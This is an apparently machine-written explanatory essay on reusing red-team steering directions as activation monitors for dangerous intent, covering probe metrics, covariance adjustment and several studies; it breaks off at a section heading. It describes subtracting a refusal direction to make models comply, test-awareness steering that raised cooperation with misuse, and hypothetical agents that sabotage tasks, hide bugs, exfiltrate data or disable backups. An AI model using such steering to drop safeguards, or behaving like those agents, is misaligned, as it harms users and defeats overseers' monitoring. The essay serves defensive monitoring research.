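# Using steering directions found by red-teaming as runtime monitors for dangerous intent

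## Steering, probing and the proposal to reuse attack directions

Activation monitoring supervises a language model by reading the numbers it computes internally as it runs, in addition to or instead of the text it produces. For example, Google DeepMind runs such monitors on its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues describe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). A more ambitious use would be to catch the model itself deceiving its users, planning harm, or seeking to coordinate with other AI systems.

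One proposal for detecting dangerous intent starts from red-teaming, the practice of attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses. Some red-teamers add a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's internal state to make it refuse less, lie more or side with other AIs. The proposal is to keep that pattern and measure how much of it is present during ordinary use, when nobody has added it. A high reading would warn the operator.

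### Activations and directions

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and sends the vector through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers. Each layer computes an update from the token's vector and the vectors of earlier tokens, then adds it to the token's vector. This running total is called the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer is an activation, written h.

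An activation in this model consists of 4,096 numbers. A single number rarely means much on its own, so researchers look for directions, which are vectors of the same length. The working hypothesis is that a concept such as truthfulness has a direction, and that activations from texts that exhibit the concept lie further along it than activations from texts that don't.

To find a direction, researchers build a contrast set, two groups of examples that differ in the behaviour of interest and, ideally, in nothing else. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, use a design from earlier work on deception. They take 306 true statements, cut off the last five words of each, and put the fragment in the model's mouth twice, once after an instruction that it is an honest assistant and once after an instruction that it is a deceptive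 one. They then compare activations on the fragment alone, where the words are identical. The usual comparison is the mean difference:

v = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ is the average activation of the group that shows the behaviour, and μ⁻ is the average of the group that does not. Subtracting μ⁻ from μ⁺ cancels what the two groups share and leaves their differences, including unintended ones.

The vector v has two uses. The first is steering. While the model runs, an experimenter replaces its activations at a chosen layer:

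h becomes h + a·v

The steering strength, a, pushes the model towards the behaviour when it is positive and away from it when it is negative. If a is too large in either direction, the text becomes incoherent. An attack direction is a steering direction that red-teamers have kept because adding or subtracting it produces unsafe behaviour. The best-known example is the refusal direction. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) computes it from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracts it to make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse.

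The other use is probing, which leaves the model alone and reads from it. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations and returns a score. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies v and h number by number and adds up the products:

score = v·h = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … 

The monitor raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. Each token in a conversation has its own score, so the monitor also needs a rule for combining them, such as taking the average, the maximum or the last token's score. The mean difference is only one way to choose v. Logistic regression finds the weights that best separate the two groups, and a covariance adjustment corrects the mean difference for how widely activations vary within each group.

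In a toy example with two numbers per activation, the deceptive group averages (4, 1) and the honest group averages (1, 3), so v = (3, −2). Steering the honest average with a = 1 gives (1, 3) + (3, −2) = (4, 1), which is the deceptive average. Used as a probe, v gives the honest average a score of 3·1 − 2·3 = −3 and the deceptive average a score of 3·4 − 2·1 = 10. If the threshold is halfway between these scores, at 3.5, the probe flags a new activation of (3, 2), which scores 5.

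Steering raises the probe's score automatically, whether or not the model's behaviour changes, because v·(h + a·v) = v·h + a·|v|², where |v|² is the squared length of v (13 in the toy case, which is how −3 became 10). *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (Torop, Masoomi and Dy, 2026) describes this as spoofing the presence of a concept. So if a red-teamer steers a model into lying and then sees a high score at the steered layer, that score gives no evidence of how the probe would score a model that lies without steering.

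### Scores, thresholds and AUROC

An operator has to choose a threshold score above which the monitor raises an alarm. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags, and recall (also called the true-positive rate) is the share of dangerous cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but never reduce them. A common way to set the threshold is to choose a tolerable false-positive rate first. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, score a sample of harmless prompts and set the threshold so that only 1% or 5% of them score higher.

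Many studies report a different number, the AUROC, which needs no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly drawn dangerous case outscores a randomly drawn harmless one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. (The letters stand for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves.)

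A probe with a high AUROC can still have very poor recall. Suppose Probe A scores 100 harmless conversations and 10 dangerous ones. It gives 94 of the harmless conversations scores below 4 and the other six, perhaps questions from security professionals, scores between 7 and 8. Eight of the dangerous conversations score between 5 and 6, and two score 9. Each of the eight outscores 94 harmless conversations, and each of the two outscores all 100, so the dangerous conversation scores higher in 752 + 200 = 952 of the 1,000 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.952. If the operator can tolerate only one false alarm per hundred harmless conversations, the threshold has to be above 7, and the probe misses eight of the ten dangerous conversations.

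Probe B, by contrast, ranks nine of the ten dangerous conversations above all 100 harmless ones, but ranks the tenth above only 52 of them. It therefore orders 900 + 52 = 952 pairs correctly, which gives the same AUROC.

| | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 6% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe A | 0.952 | 20% | 100% |
| Probe B | 0.952 | 90% | 90% |

B is much better for an operator who can tolerate very few false alarms, while A is better for one who can tolerate six in a hundred. AUROC does not distinguish them because it averages over all thresholds, including those nobody would use. Carlini, Chien and colleagues made this point in computer security in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021). They argued that attacks that try to tell whether a given example was in a model's training data should be judged by their true-positive rate at very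 low false-positive rates, 0.1% or less. Tehabsim and colleagues ask researchers to also judge detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its own safeguards, at low false-positive rates.

Bajwa and Poesio nonetheless make AUROC their main measure for probes, because different kinds of probe score on different scales and no single threshold is fair to all of them. That seems reasonable for comparing probes in a laboratory, although setting each probe's threshold to give the same false-positive rate would also solve the scale problem. AUROC isn't enough for deployment. As Gao argues in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), an operator deploys a score, a rule for combining scores and a threshold that may stop a task or call in a human. How many of the resulting alarms are real also depends on the base rate, which is how common dangerous cases are in the traffic.

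### Why reuse an attack direction

Red-teamers have added an attack direction to the model's activations and seen its behaviour change, which is evidence that an ordinary probe lacks. A probe can learn to tell deceptive transcripts from honest ones by their topic, their length or a recurring phrase, and adding its direction might not affect the model's honesty.

This evidence is probably more useful than the direction itself. Finding a direction takes little compute or data. UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*, a university report on a study published in *Science* in February 2026, reports that one concept took less than a minute on a single graphics processor and fewer than 500 training examples. Checking what a direction does to a model across many prompts takes longer, but red-teamers do that anyway.

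Reading the direction also takes very little compute. The usual alternative is a text monitor, a second language model that reads the first one's outputs or reasoning and rates how suspicious they are. Kramár and colleagues note that this could double the cost of a service if the second model is about as capable as the first. A probe reuses activations the first model has already computed. In an eight-billion-parameter model, one dot product takes about four thousand multiplications per token, against roughly eight billion for the pass that produces the activations. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, call probing "free" at the time of use for this reason, but warn that it may need a lot of labelled training data. The red team may already have some of that data, since it had to assemble a contrast set to find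 its direction.

Another hope is that a model's activations may encode misbehaviour that it never puts into words. Many current models write out a chain of thought, a stretch of reasoning before the answer, and text monitors rely heavily on it. But the written reasoning does not always match the computation that produced the answer, and future models may write less of it or none. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) describes this hope and recent doubts about it.

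A case from April 2026 includes most elements of the proposal. In the system card (a developer's safety report) for its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked whether the model sometimes recognised a safety test without mentioning it. Its researchers computed a mean-difference vector from synthetic prompts that described the same situations with and without announcing a test, then used the vector as a probe on simulated conversations. In one of these, the model played a shopping assistant on a fictional darknet market and declined to arrange a purchase of weapons-grade uranium. In its written reasoning, the model discussed nuclear proliferation but never mentioned that this might be a test. The probe's reading for this transcript was among its top 5%, and a second tool, which turns activations into English descriptions, returned phrases about a safety evaluation.

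The researchers also steered an early version of the same model. They built three related vectors that represented recognising a test, being monitored and behaving differently when observed, then subtracted them during simulated audits. Misaligned behaviour rose moderately, with the largest effect on cooperation with people trying to misuse the model. Random vectors had weaker effects or none that was statistically significant. Directions that make a model more willing to help with misuse when subtracted are attack directions in the sense above.

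This is only partly encouraging. Anthropic found the probe somewhat noisy and only weakly correlated with the second tool. The researchers read one vector and subtracted others, which came from separate contrast sets. Recognising a test also differs from intending harm, and is at best a reason to distrust the model's good behaviour in that test.

### The argument, premise by premise

The inference from "this direction makes the model misbehave" to "this direction will warn us when the model is about to misbehave" requires something like the following premises.

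1. The attack direction bears on the behaviour. Adding it has to change whether the model deceives or plans harm, and not just its tone, its fluency or its readiness to say yes. Red-teaming supplies direct evidence here, though only for the prompts and steering strengths that the red-teamers tried.

2. It can be read as well as added. Steering is an intervention and probing is an observation, and success at one does not guarantee success at the other. A model might react strongly to a push along some direction and yet hardly vary along it in ordinary use, in which case there would be little to read. Torop and colleagues treat the link between detecting a concept and controlling it as a key assumption behind steering vectors, and one that can fail.

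3. What it reads is intent. A model that is about to lie, a model that is writing a novel about a liar and a model that is answering a question about fraud could all score high on a "deception" direction. The operator wants an alarm for the first of these. Since v contains every average difference between the two halves of the contrast set, a lot depends on how well its builders matched them.

4. It responds when nobody induced the behaviour. In the contrast set an instruction tells the model to be deceptive, and under steering the score goes up by construction. Neither shows that a model which comes to deceive for reasons of its own would produce similar activations.

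5. False alarms are tolerable. There has to be a threshold at which the probe catches a useful share of dangerous cases while flagging few enough harmless ones for the operator to deal with. The threshold also has to keep its false-positive rate on real traffic, which may look quite unlike the sample that set it.

6. It holds under pressure. Users who want to get past the monitor will rephrase their requests until something works. Developers will go on training the model, which can move its activations while v stays where it was.

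7. It adds to monitors that read text. Gao gives a short argument that it cannot do so in principle. Activations are a fixed function of the text that goes into the model, so someone who has all of that text, and unlimited skill in interpreting it, can predict the model's behaviour at least as well as someone who has only the activations. Real text monitors have limited skill, and some of them see only part of the text. The premise therefore has to be that a probe makes something easier or cheaper to extract, or that it covers for text the other monitor lacks.

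Some of these premises matter more than others. If an attack direction steers well but detects badly, an operator can still train a better probe on the contrast set that produced it. The red team would then have contributed data instead of a ready-made detector, which is a weaker but still useful version of the proposal. A probe that adds nothing to what a text monitor detects may still be useful as a first screen, since it takes less compute and can select which conversations to send to the text monitor. The proposal seems harder to salvage if the probe's score stays flat when a model deceives without being told to. The probe might still catch users who instruct a model to lie, but an operator can often see that instruction in the prompt.

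## Whether a direction that steers a model can also detect

The simplest monitor measures activations along the unmodified attack direction, v. This usually beats guessing, but correcting v for background variation often works much better and needs no further red-teaming. The correction assumes that dangerous and harmless activations really differ along v, which isn't true of some directions that steer a model very effectively.

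### Patterns and filters

A direction steers a model if adding it to the activations makes the later layers respond in the intended way. It can also serve as a monitor only if using it to weight the activations gives a sum that is high for dangerous cases and low for harmless ones, even though the conversations vary widely in topic and style.

Neuroscientists encountered this difference when they trained classifiers on brain recordings and then tried to read the weights as a map of the brain. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) explains the mistake by distinguishing patterns from filters. A pattern describes how much each measurement channel rises when the signal rises by one unit. A filter is the set of weights that recovers the signal from the measurements.

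In their first example, channel 1 records the signal plus a strong heartbeat, and channel 2 records only the heartbeat. The pattern is (1, 0), because the signal appears only in channel 1. The best filter is (1, −1), because subtracting channel 2 removes the heartbeat. The two weights are equal in size, even though channel 2 contains no signal.

The pattern and the filter are not interchangeable. Using the pattern as a filter reads only channel 1, so the score jumps with every heartbeat. Adding the filter to the measurements to raise the signal has the same effect as raising the signal by two units and lowering the heartbeat by one, since (1, −1) = 2·(1, 0) − (1, 1).

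The mean difference v is a pattern, an average shift in activations, which makes it a natural thing to steer with. To turn it into a filter, one needs the covariance matrix Σ, a table of how widely each number in the activation varies within a group and how each pair of numbers varies together. If the activations of both groups follow bell curves (Gaussian distributions) with the same Σ, the best linear detector is

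w = Σ⁻¹v

Multiplying by the inverse of Σ shrinks the weights along directions in which activations vary widely for other reasons, and enlarges them where activations hardly vary. The result is Fisher's discriminant, also called the covariance-adjusted direction. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) point out in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that, under these assumptions, no other score of any kind reaches a higher AUROC. If activations varied equally in all directions, w and v would point the same way.

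### An example in two dimensions

Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the deceptive group averages 3 more than the honest group on both, so v = (3, 3). Within each group, the two numbers vary independently. The first has a variance of 25, perhaps because it also depends on the subject of the conversation, and the second has a variance of 1. The group averages are then 0.6 standard deviations apart on the first number and 3 on the second.

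An operator who uses v itself as the monitor scores each case as 3h₁ + 3h₂. The average scores of the honest and deceptive groups differ by 9 + 9 = 18. The variance within each group is 9·25 + 9·1 = 234, which gives a standard deviation of 15.3, so the averages are 18/15.3 = 1.18 standard deviations apart. For bell curves of equal width, the AUROC is Φ(1.18/√2) = 0.80, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A false-positive rate of 1% puts the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the honest average and 1.15 above the deceptive average, so only 13% of deceptive cases score above it.

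The adjusted direction divides each component of v by the matching variance, so w = (3/25, 3/1) = (0.12, 3). The two groups' average scores now differ by 0.36 + 9 = 9.36. The variance of the score is 0.0144·25 + 9·1, which is also 9.36, so its standard deviation is 3.06. The groups are therefore 9.36/3.06 = 3.06 standard deviations apart.

| Direction read | Gap in standard deviations | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives |
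|---|---|---|---|
| v = (3, 3) | 1.18 | 0.80 | 13% |
| w = (0.12, 3) | 3.06 | 0.98 | 77% |

The operator catches about six times as many deceptive cases using the same red-team vector, with only the two variances as extra information. The angle between v and w is about 43 degrees, so the directions are not very different.

The direction w may be worse than v for steering. Scaled to the same length as v, w moves an activation by (0.17, 4.24), which barely changes the first number. If the later layers respond to both numbers, adding the scaled w has less effect than adding v.

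### Probing and steering in three real models

Sadeghi and Becker looked for the same split in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They used two concepts, truthfulness (true and false answers to questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark) and sentiment (positive and negative Yelp reviews).

Real activations raise a problem that the toy case hides. Σ has a row and a column for each of several thousand dimensions, and the researchers had fewer examples than dimensions, so the estimated matrix has no inverse. Their solution is a standard one, which is to add a constant λ to every variance before inverting:

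w_λ = (Σ + λI)⁻¹v, rescaled to length 1

I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. When λ is very large, it outweighs Σ and the formula gives the mean difference. Lowering λ gives the measured covariance more weight, which gradually moves the direction from the usual steering vector to a covariance-adjusted detector. The researchers state λ as a multiple of τ, the average variance per dimension, because τ is about 0.01 in Llama and several thousand in Gemma.

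Sadeghi and Becker tried 13 values of λ plus the mean difference itself, and measured how well each direction detected and steered. A direction can seem to steer powerfully just because it disrupts the model more, so they also measured how much each push changed the model's next-word predictions on unrelated Wikipedia sentences. They then compared the directions at strengths that produced equal changes in those predictions.

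Detection was best near λ = τ in all six combinations of model and concept, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. At the mean difference it was 0.60 to 0.89. Steering worked best between 10τ and 316τ, much closer to the mean difference. The researchers then repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model. In 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering directions lay at or beyond the best detecting ones on the side of the mean difference. ("At or beyond" counts ties, so this is a slightly lenient test.)

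The range of 0.60 to 0.89 applies to the simplest version of the proposal, in which an operator reads a steering vector directly. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, this range would correspond to a recall of about 2% to 28% at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 56% to 72% for the best detectors. These conversions are only a rough guide, because Sadeghi and Becker do not report recall and real scores may have heavier tails.

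The loss from using the best detector to steer is less predictable. For truthfulness, it steered only 21% to 64% as strongly as the mean difference, but for sentiment it steered about equally well. An intermediate direction beat the mean difference on sentiment by 27% to 56%, but this advantage shrank or disappeared once the researchers used matching texts for probing and steering.

The detector reads the last token of a true or false answer that someone else wrote, so it has not been shown to catch a model that is itself lying, which matters a lot for monitoring. The test examples also come from the same datasets as the examples used to set the direction, which favours any detector fitted closely to those datasets.

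Sadeghi and Becker also moved directions between models, which would be useful if a red team works on one model and the operator runs another. They fitted a linear map from each model's activations to each other model's, using neutral text only. A steering direction is a displacement, so the map from A to B can be used to transfer it. Transferring a probe from A to B requires the map from B to A. If M is the matrix of that map, then h_A is approximately M·h_B plus a constant, where h_A and h_B are the two models' activations. The probe's score in A, w·h_A, is therefore approximately (Mᵀw)·h_B plus a constant, so the right probe for B is Mᵀw, where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns swapped.

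Probes moved this way kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of B's own probe, or an AUROC of very roughly 0.87 to 0.94. Steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of their effect and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. Nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by the researchers' preset thresholds, and the probes' ratios look better partly because their AUROCs are close to the maximum. Still, for an operator, this suggests converting the direction into a probe in the model where the red team found it, then moving the probe.

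### Directions that steer but hardly detect

The covariance adjustment can help only if the steering direction lies where the two groups differ. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) compares a behaviour whose steering direction meets this condition with one whose direction apparently doesn't, both in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model.

For output format, the same direction both steered the model and detected the behavior. When the researchers asked the model for JSON, a format for structured data, it wrapped the answer in the markers that set off a block of code. They built a direction directly from the model's output weights by subtracting the weights that promote the code marker from those that promote an opening brace. Adding this direction at layers 20 to 25 removed the markers from every answer. Measuring the model's activations along it separated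 wrapped from unwrapped answers almost perfectly. None of 100 random directions of the same length affected the format.

The difficult case is hallucination. The researchers asked about invented places and things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and the model often answered as if they existed. From layer 5 onwards, a classifier on the activations and the mean difference both separated invented names from real ones perfectly. But adding the mean difference made the model fabricate more. The direction that controlled refusal again came from the output weights, and promoted words such as "cannot" over words such as "Yes". It detected invented names with an AUROC of only about 0.7.

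The researchers summarise the gap with cosines, which are 1 for directions that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The refusal direction had a cosine of 0.12 with a detector built from output weights and −0.06 with the mean difference. Unrelated directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have cosines with a magnitude of about 0.02, so 0.12 is a real but slight alignment. The cosine with the output-weight detector stayed between 0.12 and 0.20 across four models from three families.

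A red team can't use this cosine to predict whether a steering direction will also detect. When Galeone and colleagues built a format detector from activations instead of output weights, it was nearly perpendicular to the direction that controls format, even though that direction also detects format almost perfectly. Their two hallucination detectors were nearly perpendicular to each other (cosine 0.11), although both separated the groups almost perfectly. In thousands of dimensions, many unrelated directions can separate the same two groups, so the angle between a steering direction and any one of them is weak evidence of whether the steering direction detects. A high cosine doesn't guarantee detection either. In the toy example it is 0.73, and reading the steering direction still misses most of what the detector catches. The only dependable test is to score labelled examples with the steering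 direction itself.

The hallucination result is slightly weaker evidence against using steering directions as detectors than it seems, because the two directions have different targets. The detector detects whether a name is real, a fact about the question, while the steering direction controls whether the model declines to answer. We have no strong reason to expect a direction that controls declining to also track made-up names. Red-teamers can easily confuse refusal with harmfulness in the same way, and the next section separates the two.

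*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) suggests why a direction's ability to steer a model can differ from its ability to separate inputs. It treats the path from a layer to the model's output as approximately linear, so the effect of adding v depends on how the output weights act on v, not on how activations vary between inputs. In its experiments, some concepts were clearly present at layers where steering had no effect. Steering worked only at late layers, such as layer 22 in Gemma and layer 13 in OLMo, another open model. An operator should therefore search for the best layer to read rather than assume it is the one where the attack worked.

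Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found a similar disconnect across 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, including deception and manipulation. The distance between the two halves of the contrast set had almost no correlation with how well the vector steered (r = −0.045), so a successful attack gives little idea of how large that distance is. But Bas and Novak did not divide the distance by the spread within each half, so it is a poor stand-in for detection performance.

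### Nine ways of finding a direction

In the broadest side-by-side comparison, *Compositional Unalignment*, Lee, Shu and Xiong (2026) studied models that take images as well as text. They looked at requests in which the picture and the words are each harmless alone but dangerous together, such as a photograph of a fire with a question about the warmest place to put one's hands. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B to respond safely to such requests, then applied nine standard methods for finding the direction that marks them.

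For each direction, they measured how well it detected the dangerous combinations and what happened when they removed it by deleting the component of each activation that lies along it. Before removal, the model answered safely on 76.2% of 80 test inputs. That rate should fall if the model relied on the deleted component to respond safely.

| What the researchers removed | AUROC as a detector | Change in safe answers, in points | Coherent answers |
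|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 0.678 | −10.5 | 95.4% |
| Mass-mean probe | 1.000 | −2.5 | 99.5% |
| Iterative nullspace projection | 1.000 | −2.5 | 99.3% |
| Fisher's discriminant | 1.000 | −6.2 | 98.9% |
| Logistic regression | 1.000 | −7.5 | 98.8% |
| Contrastive activation addition | 0.829 | −5.0 | 99.6% |
| Mean difference | 0.829 | −11.7 | 99.1% |
| Principal components 1 to 4 | 0.804 | −24.1 | 89.8% |
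| Principal components 5 to 8 | 0.667 | −41 | 54.2% |
| LEACE, a concept-erasure method | 0.865 | −26.3 | 5.5% |
| Representation engineering | 0.805 | −45 | 40.4% |

The four perfect detectors changed behaviour less than random directions did. Removing the mean difference lowered the safe rate by about as much as removing random directions. The large drops further down the table come mostly from damage to the model, judging by the last column. One answer out of 80 is 1.25 points, so the differences among the first seven rows are a few answers each. In a second version of the model, with more elaborate safety training, removing the mean difference lowered the safe rate by only 0.7 points, compared with 9.8 for random directions.

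The table's detection results agree with Sadeghi and Becker's, but for harm instead of truthfulness. Reading the mean difference gives 0.829, and adjusting it for covariance gives 1.000.

In the top row, random directions average an AUROC of 0.678. They should average 0.5 unless someone picks the better sign for each, since reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.3 into 0.7. The higher average suggests that something like this happened here. Whatever the reason, the mean difference's AUROC of 0.829 looks much less impressive next to 0.678 than next to 0.5.

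The best detectors have very little effect on behaviour, but a monitor can work well with a direction the model does not use, provided that the direction correlates with the danger. Attack directions were attractive, however, because somebody had seen them change behaviour, and a converted direction w is not the vector v that the red team added. Some of what the red team learned about v still bears on the quantity that w measures, even if adding w itself would do little. In Haufe's terms, w is the filter that estimates how much of the pattern v an activation contains, after discounting what other sources contribute.

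### One vector for both uses

Other researchers have successfully used the same vectors for steering and detection. In the *Science* study that UC San Diego reported on, they extracted directions for hundreds of concepts and used them to change how Llama and Gemma models behaved. They also built monitors for toxic and hallucinated content from the same representations, and these monitors were more accurate than language models that judged the text directly.

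The researchers began with detection, training a predictor at each layer to tell whether a concept was present and taking the direction to which the predictor was most sensitive. Adding that direction then steered the model, in some cases better than the mean difference did. For example, it could make a model translate Python code into JavaScript. They find this surprising because it isn't obvious why a direction that distinguishes two languages should also make a model translate between them, and they leave the link between detection and steering as an open question.

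This is good evidence that detection and steering can use the same internal structure. It is weaker evidence that a single attack vector can serve as a monitor by itself, because the study's strongest monitors mostly combine several directions from many layers and add a trained classifier.

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) is closer to the proposal, since it uses the same vector to steer and to detect. From a description of a trait, such as evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or a tendency to hallucinate, an automated pipeline generates a contrast set. The persona vector is the set's mean difference, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. The contrast set can be small. Bas and Novak's version has 200 examples, made by combining five instructions that encourage the trait and five that discourage it with 20 questions each.

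In *Persona vectors*, injecting the vectors made the model express the traits, which the researchers take as evidence of cause and effect. The paper also confirms that the vectors are useful for monitoring a model's personality during deployment. A red team could presumably use the same method for a tendency to deceive or to side with other AIs, if the contrast set were as easy to build.

These results are compatible with Sadeghi and Becker's, because reading the mean difference directly works well if the groups are far enough apart. In the toy example, a mean difference of (9, 9) instead of (3, 3), with the same variances, gives an AUROC of 0.99 and a recall of 89% at 1% false positives without any adjustment. An instruction to be evil may well move activations that far. A model that drops one misleading sentence into an otherwise normal answer probably moves them less, and the covariance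 adjustment helps in such cases. Noise is also a bigger problem for an operator who needs an alarm for a single conversation than for one who tracks the average level of sycophancy over thousands of conversations, because averaging removes most of it.

Steering and detection can also fail together. Researchers normally extract trait vectors while the model is playing its default assistant role. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a 2026 conference paper, extracts them again while prompts put the model in other roles. Each trait's vector changed with the role, and the changes corresponded to differences in how well the vectors steered and detected. This is a problem for a monitor of dangerous intent, because a jailbreak often works by moving the model out of its assistant role.

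### Converting an attack direction into a probe

Haufe and colleagues show that, given a pattern from another source and the covariance of new data, one can solve for the filter that best extracts the signal from the new data. They add that this filter can work better than one fitted to the original data if the two datasets share the signal but differ in their noise.

Operators are in much the same position. The red team's contrast set is small and tidy, while live traffic varies in ways the red team didn't think to include. So it makes sense to take v from the contrast set and estimate Σ from unlabeled traffic. A few dangerous cases in the traffic sample add a term to Σ along v, which changes the length of w but not its direction, provided v is the true mean difference. An operator could proceed as follows.

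1. Collect examples of the behaviour without steering, since steering itself raises the score. The red team should also hand over the layer, the token positions and the contrast set along with the vector.

2. Check that v is a pattern. Score the unsteered examples with v, and compute a new mean difference from them. If the two groups hardly differ along v, as might happen with a direction that came from an optimiser or from output weights, the new mean difference should replace it.

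3. Estimate Σ from several thousand ordinary conversations, at the same layer and token positions, and compute w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹v. Sadeghi and Becker's results suggest starting at λ = τ and trying values on either side. Leaving λ out is risky. With fewer samples than dimensions, some directions show no variation at all in the sample, and the formula will put enormous weight on them.

4. Choose λ and the layer by recall at the false-positive rate that the operator can tolerate. Then set the threshold on a separate sample of harmless traffic.

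5. Compare w with its rivals on examples that played no part in the earlier steps. The rivals are v itself, an ordinary logistic-regression probe trained on the same contrast set, and a large number of random directions.

Each random direction needs the same treatment as w, which means multiplying it by (Σ + λI)⁻¹, choosing its sign on the validation examples and using its best layer. Otherwise w scores higher partly because more versions of it were tried. If w were no better than a random direction, it would outscore all of 100 random directions treated this way about 1% of the time. Galeone and colleagues also tried ten directions built from pairs of irrelevant words, which is a harder control because these directions, unlike most random ones, have some meaning to the model.

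Random directions are equally important for checking the original attack. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a study of how models plan stories, steered OLMo towards or away from social events and found that even a random direction lowered the rate of such events, by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at the two highest strengths. The real direction had a much larger effect, raising the rate by 23.7 points relative to the random one at the weaker of those strengths and lowering it by 17.8 when reversed. But the study tested only one random direction, which, as the paper acknowledges, is little evidence of what others would do.

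Sadeghi and Becker found something similar when steering models towards answering "I don't know". On questions where a model was wrong and unsure, their direction raised such answers by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in the three models, while a random direction with the same side effect raised them by 7, 9 and 1 points. When a model is close to changing its answer, steering along almost any direction may change it. A red team that tests only its chosen direction will credit that direction with the whole effect.

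The operator will probably also need to refit w more often than v. In Haufe and colleagues' simulations, filters changed much more than patterns from one dataset to the next, because filters depend on the noise. Even recordings from the same person in the same session often gave quite different filters but fairly stable patterns. If traffic changes but the behaviour still shifts activations in the same way, the operator can keep v and re-estimate Σ from recent conversations.

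If every deceptive example comes with an instruction to deceive, a probe can pass all of these checks by detecting the instruction rather than the deception.

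## Intent, and what a detector can mistake for it

Deception tends to occur alongside other things, such as an instruction to deceive. A probe can learn to detect any of these instead, so an operator needs a definition that distinguishes intent from them.

### What counts as intent, and whose it is

For monitoring purposes, a system has harmful intent if it holds a harmful aim and is disposed to act on it. A system holds an aim if its choices tend towards a particular result and it looks for another route when the first one fails. It is disposed to act on the aim if it would do so given the opportunity, even if it is currently doing something innocent. This definition does not depend on whether the system is conscious.

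Suppose an AI agent emails a customer list to the wrong address. If it made a mistake, it will correct the address once someone points it out, but if it was trying to get the list to an outsider, it will look for another way to send it. Two agents could produce the same transcript up to that point and differ only in what they would do next.

Both halves of the definition are necessary. A model that explains how a pension fraud works has to represent the fraudster's aim, but it isn't disposed to commit fraud. A model that complies with almost any request is disposed to write malware when asked, but the aim is the user's.

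Operators have to distinguish the user's intent from the model's because the two call for different responses. If a user asks for ransomware and the model refuses, the operator may want to suspend the account, and nothing is wrong with the model. If a user asks for help tidying code and the model quietly adds a back door, suspending the account would be pointless.

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, give some reason to think that recognising harm and being disposed to cause it are separate inside the model too. They searched models from the Llama and Qwen families for weights that support harmful answers but matter little for ordinary tasks. Deleting 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in an eight-billion-parameter model, sharply reduced harmful answers even under strong jailbreaks. The models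 could still recognise harmful requests, refuse them and explain why they were dangerous. Those three abilities and the ability to produce harmful answers relied on largely separate weights, so a sign that a model recognises harm does not show that it is disposed to cause any.

The researchers also studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as poor medical advice, makes it misbehave in response to unrelated, harmless requests. Deleting the weights that support harmful answers did not reduce this misbehavior, but deleting a different small set of weights did. So obeying a harmful user and misbehaving without being asked seem to rely on partly different weights. However, separate weights can still write to the same direction in the activations.

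### Six stand-ins for intent

Nobody can label intent by looking at a transcript, so researchers label something visible, such as the instruction they gave or the result they got. The table lists six visible things that a probe could detect instead of the model's own intent, with cases where the two don't match.

| Stand-in | Present without harmful intent | Absent despite harmful intent |
|---|---|---|
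| Topic | A model tells a nurse which painkillers are dangerous together | An agent that is diverting company money writes only about invoices |
| Instruction in the prompt | An agent receives an instruction to collude and refuses it | A model hides a bug that nobody told it to hide |
| Decision to refuse | A model declines to write malware | A model cheerfully accepts a task that it will sabotage |
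| Writing style | A model writes a blunt, step-by-step guide to removing a virus | A polite, well-organised report leaves out a safety defect on purpose |
| Signs of being tested | A model behaves well in an obviously staged scenario | A model steals data from a real customer's server |
| Outcome | An agent mistypes a name and deletes the wrong database | An agent tries to disable the backups but lacks permission |

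A detector can mistake signs of a test for dangerous intent, and this mistake is easy to overlook. Most examples of dangerous behaviour come from scenarios that researchers invented, while most harmless examples come from ordinary conversations. A probe trained on both could learn to detect contrived scenarios, and would then miss a model that misbehaves in a real situation.

### The refusal direction

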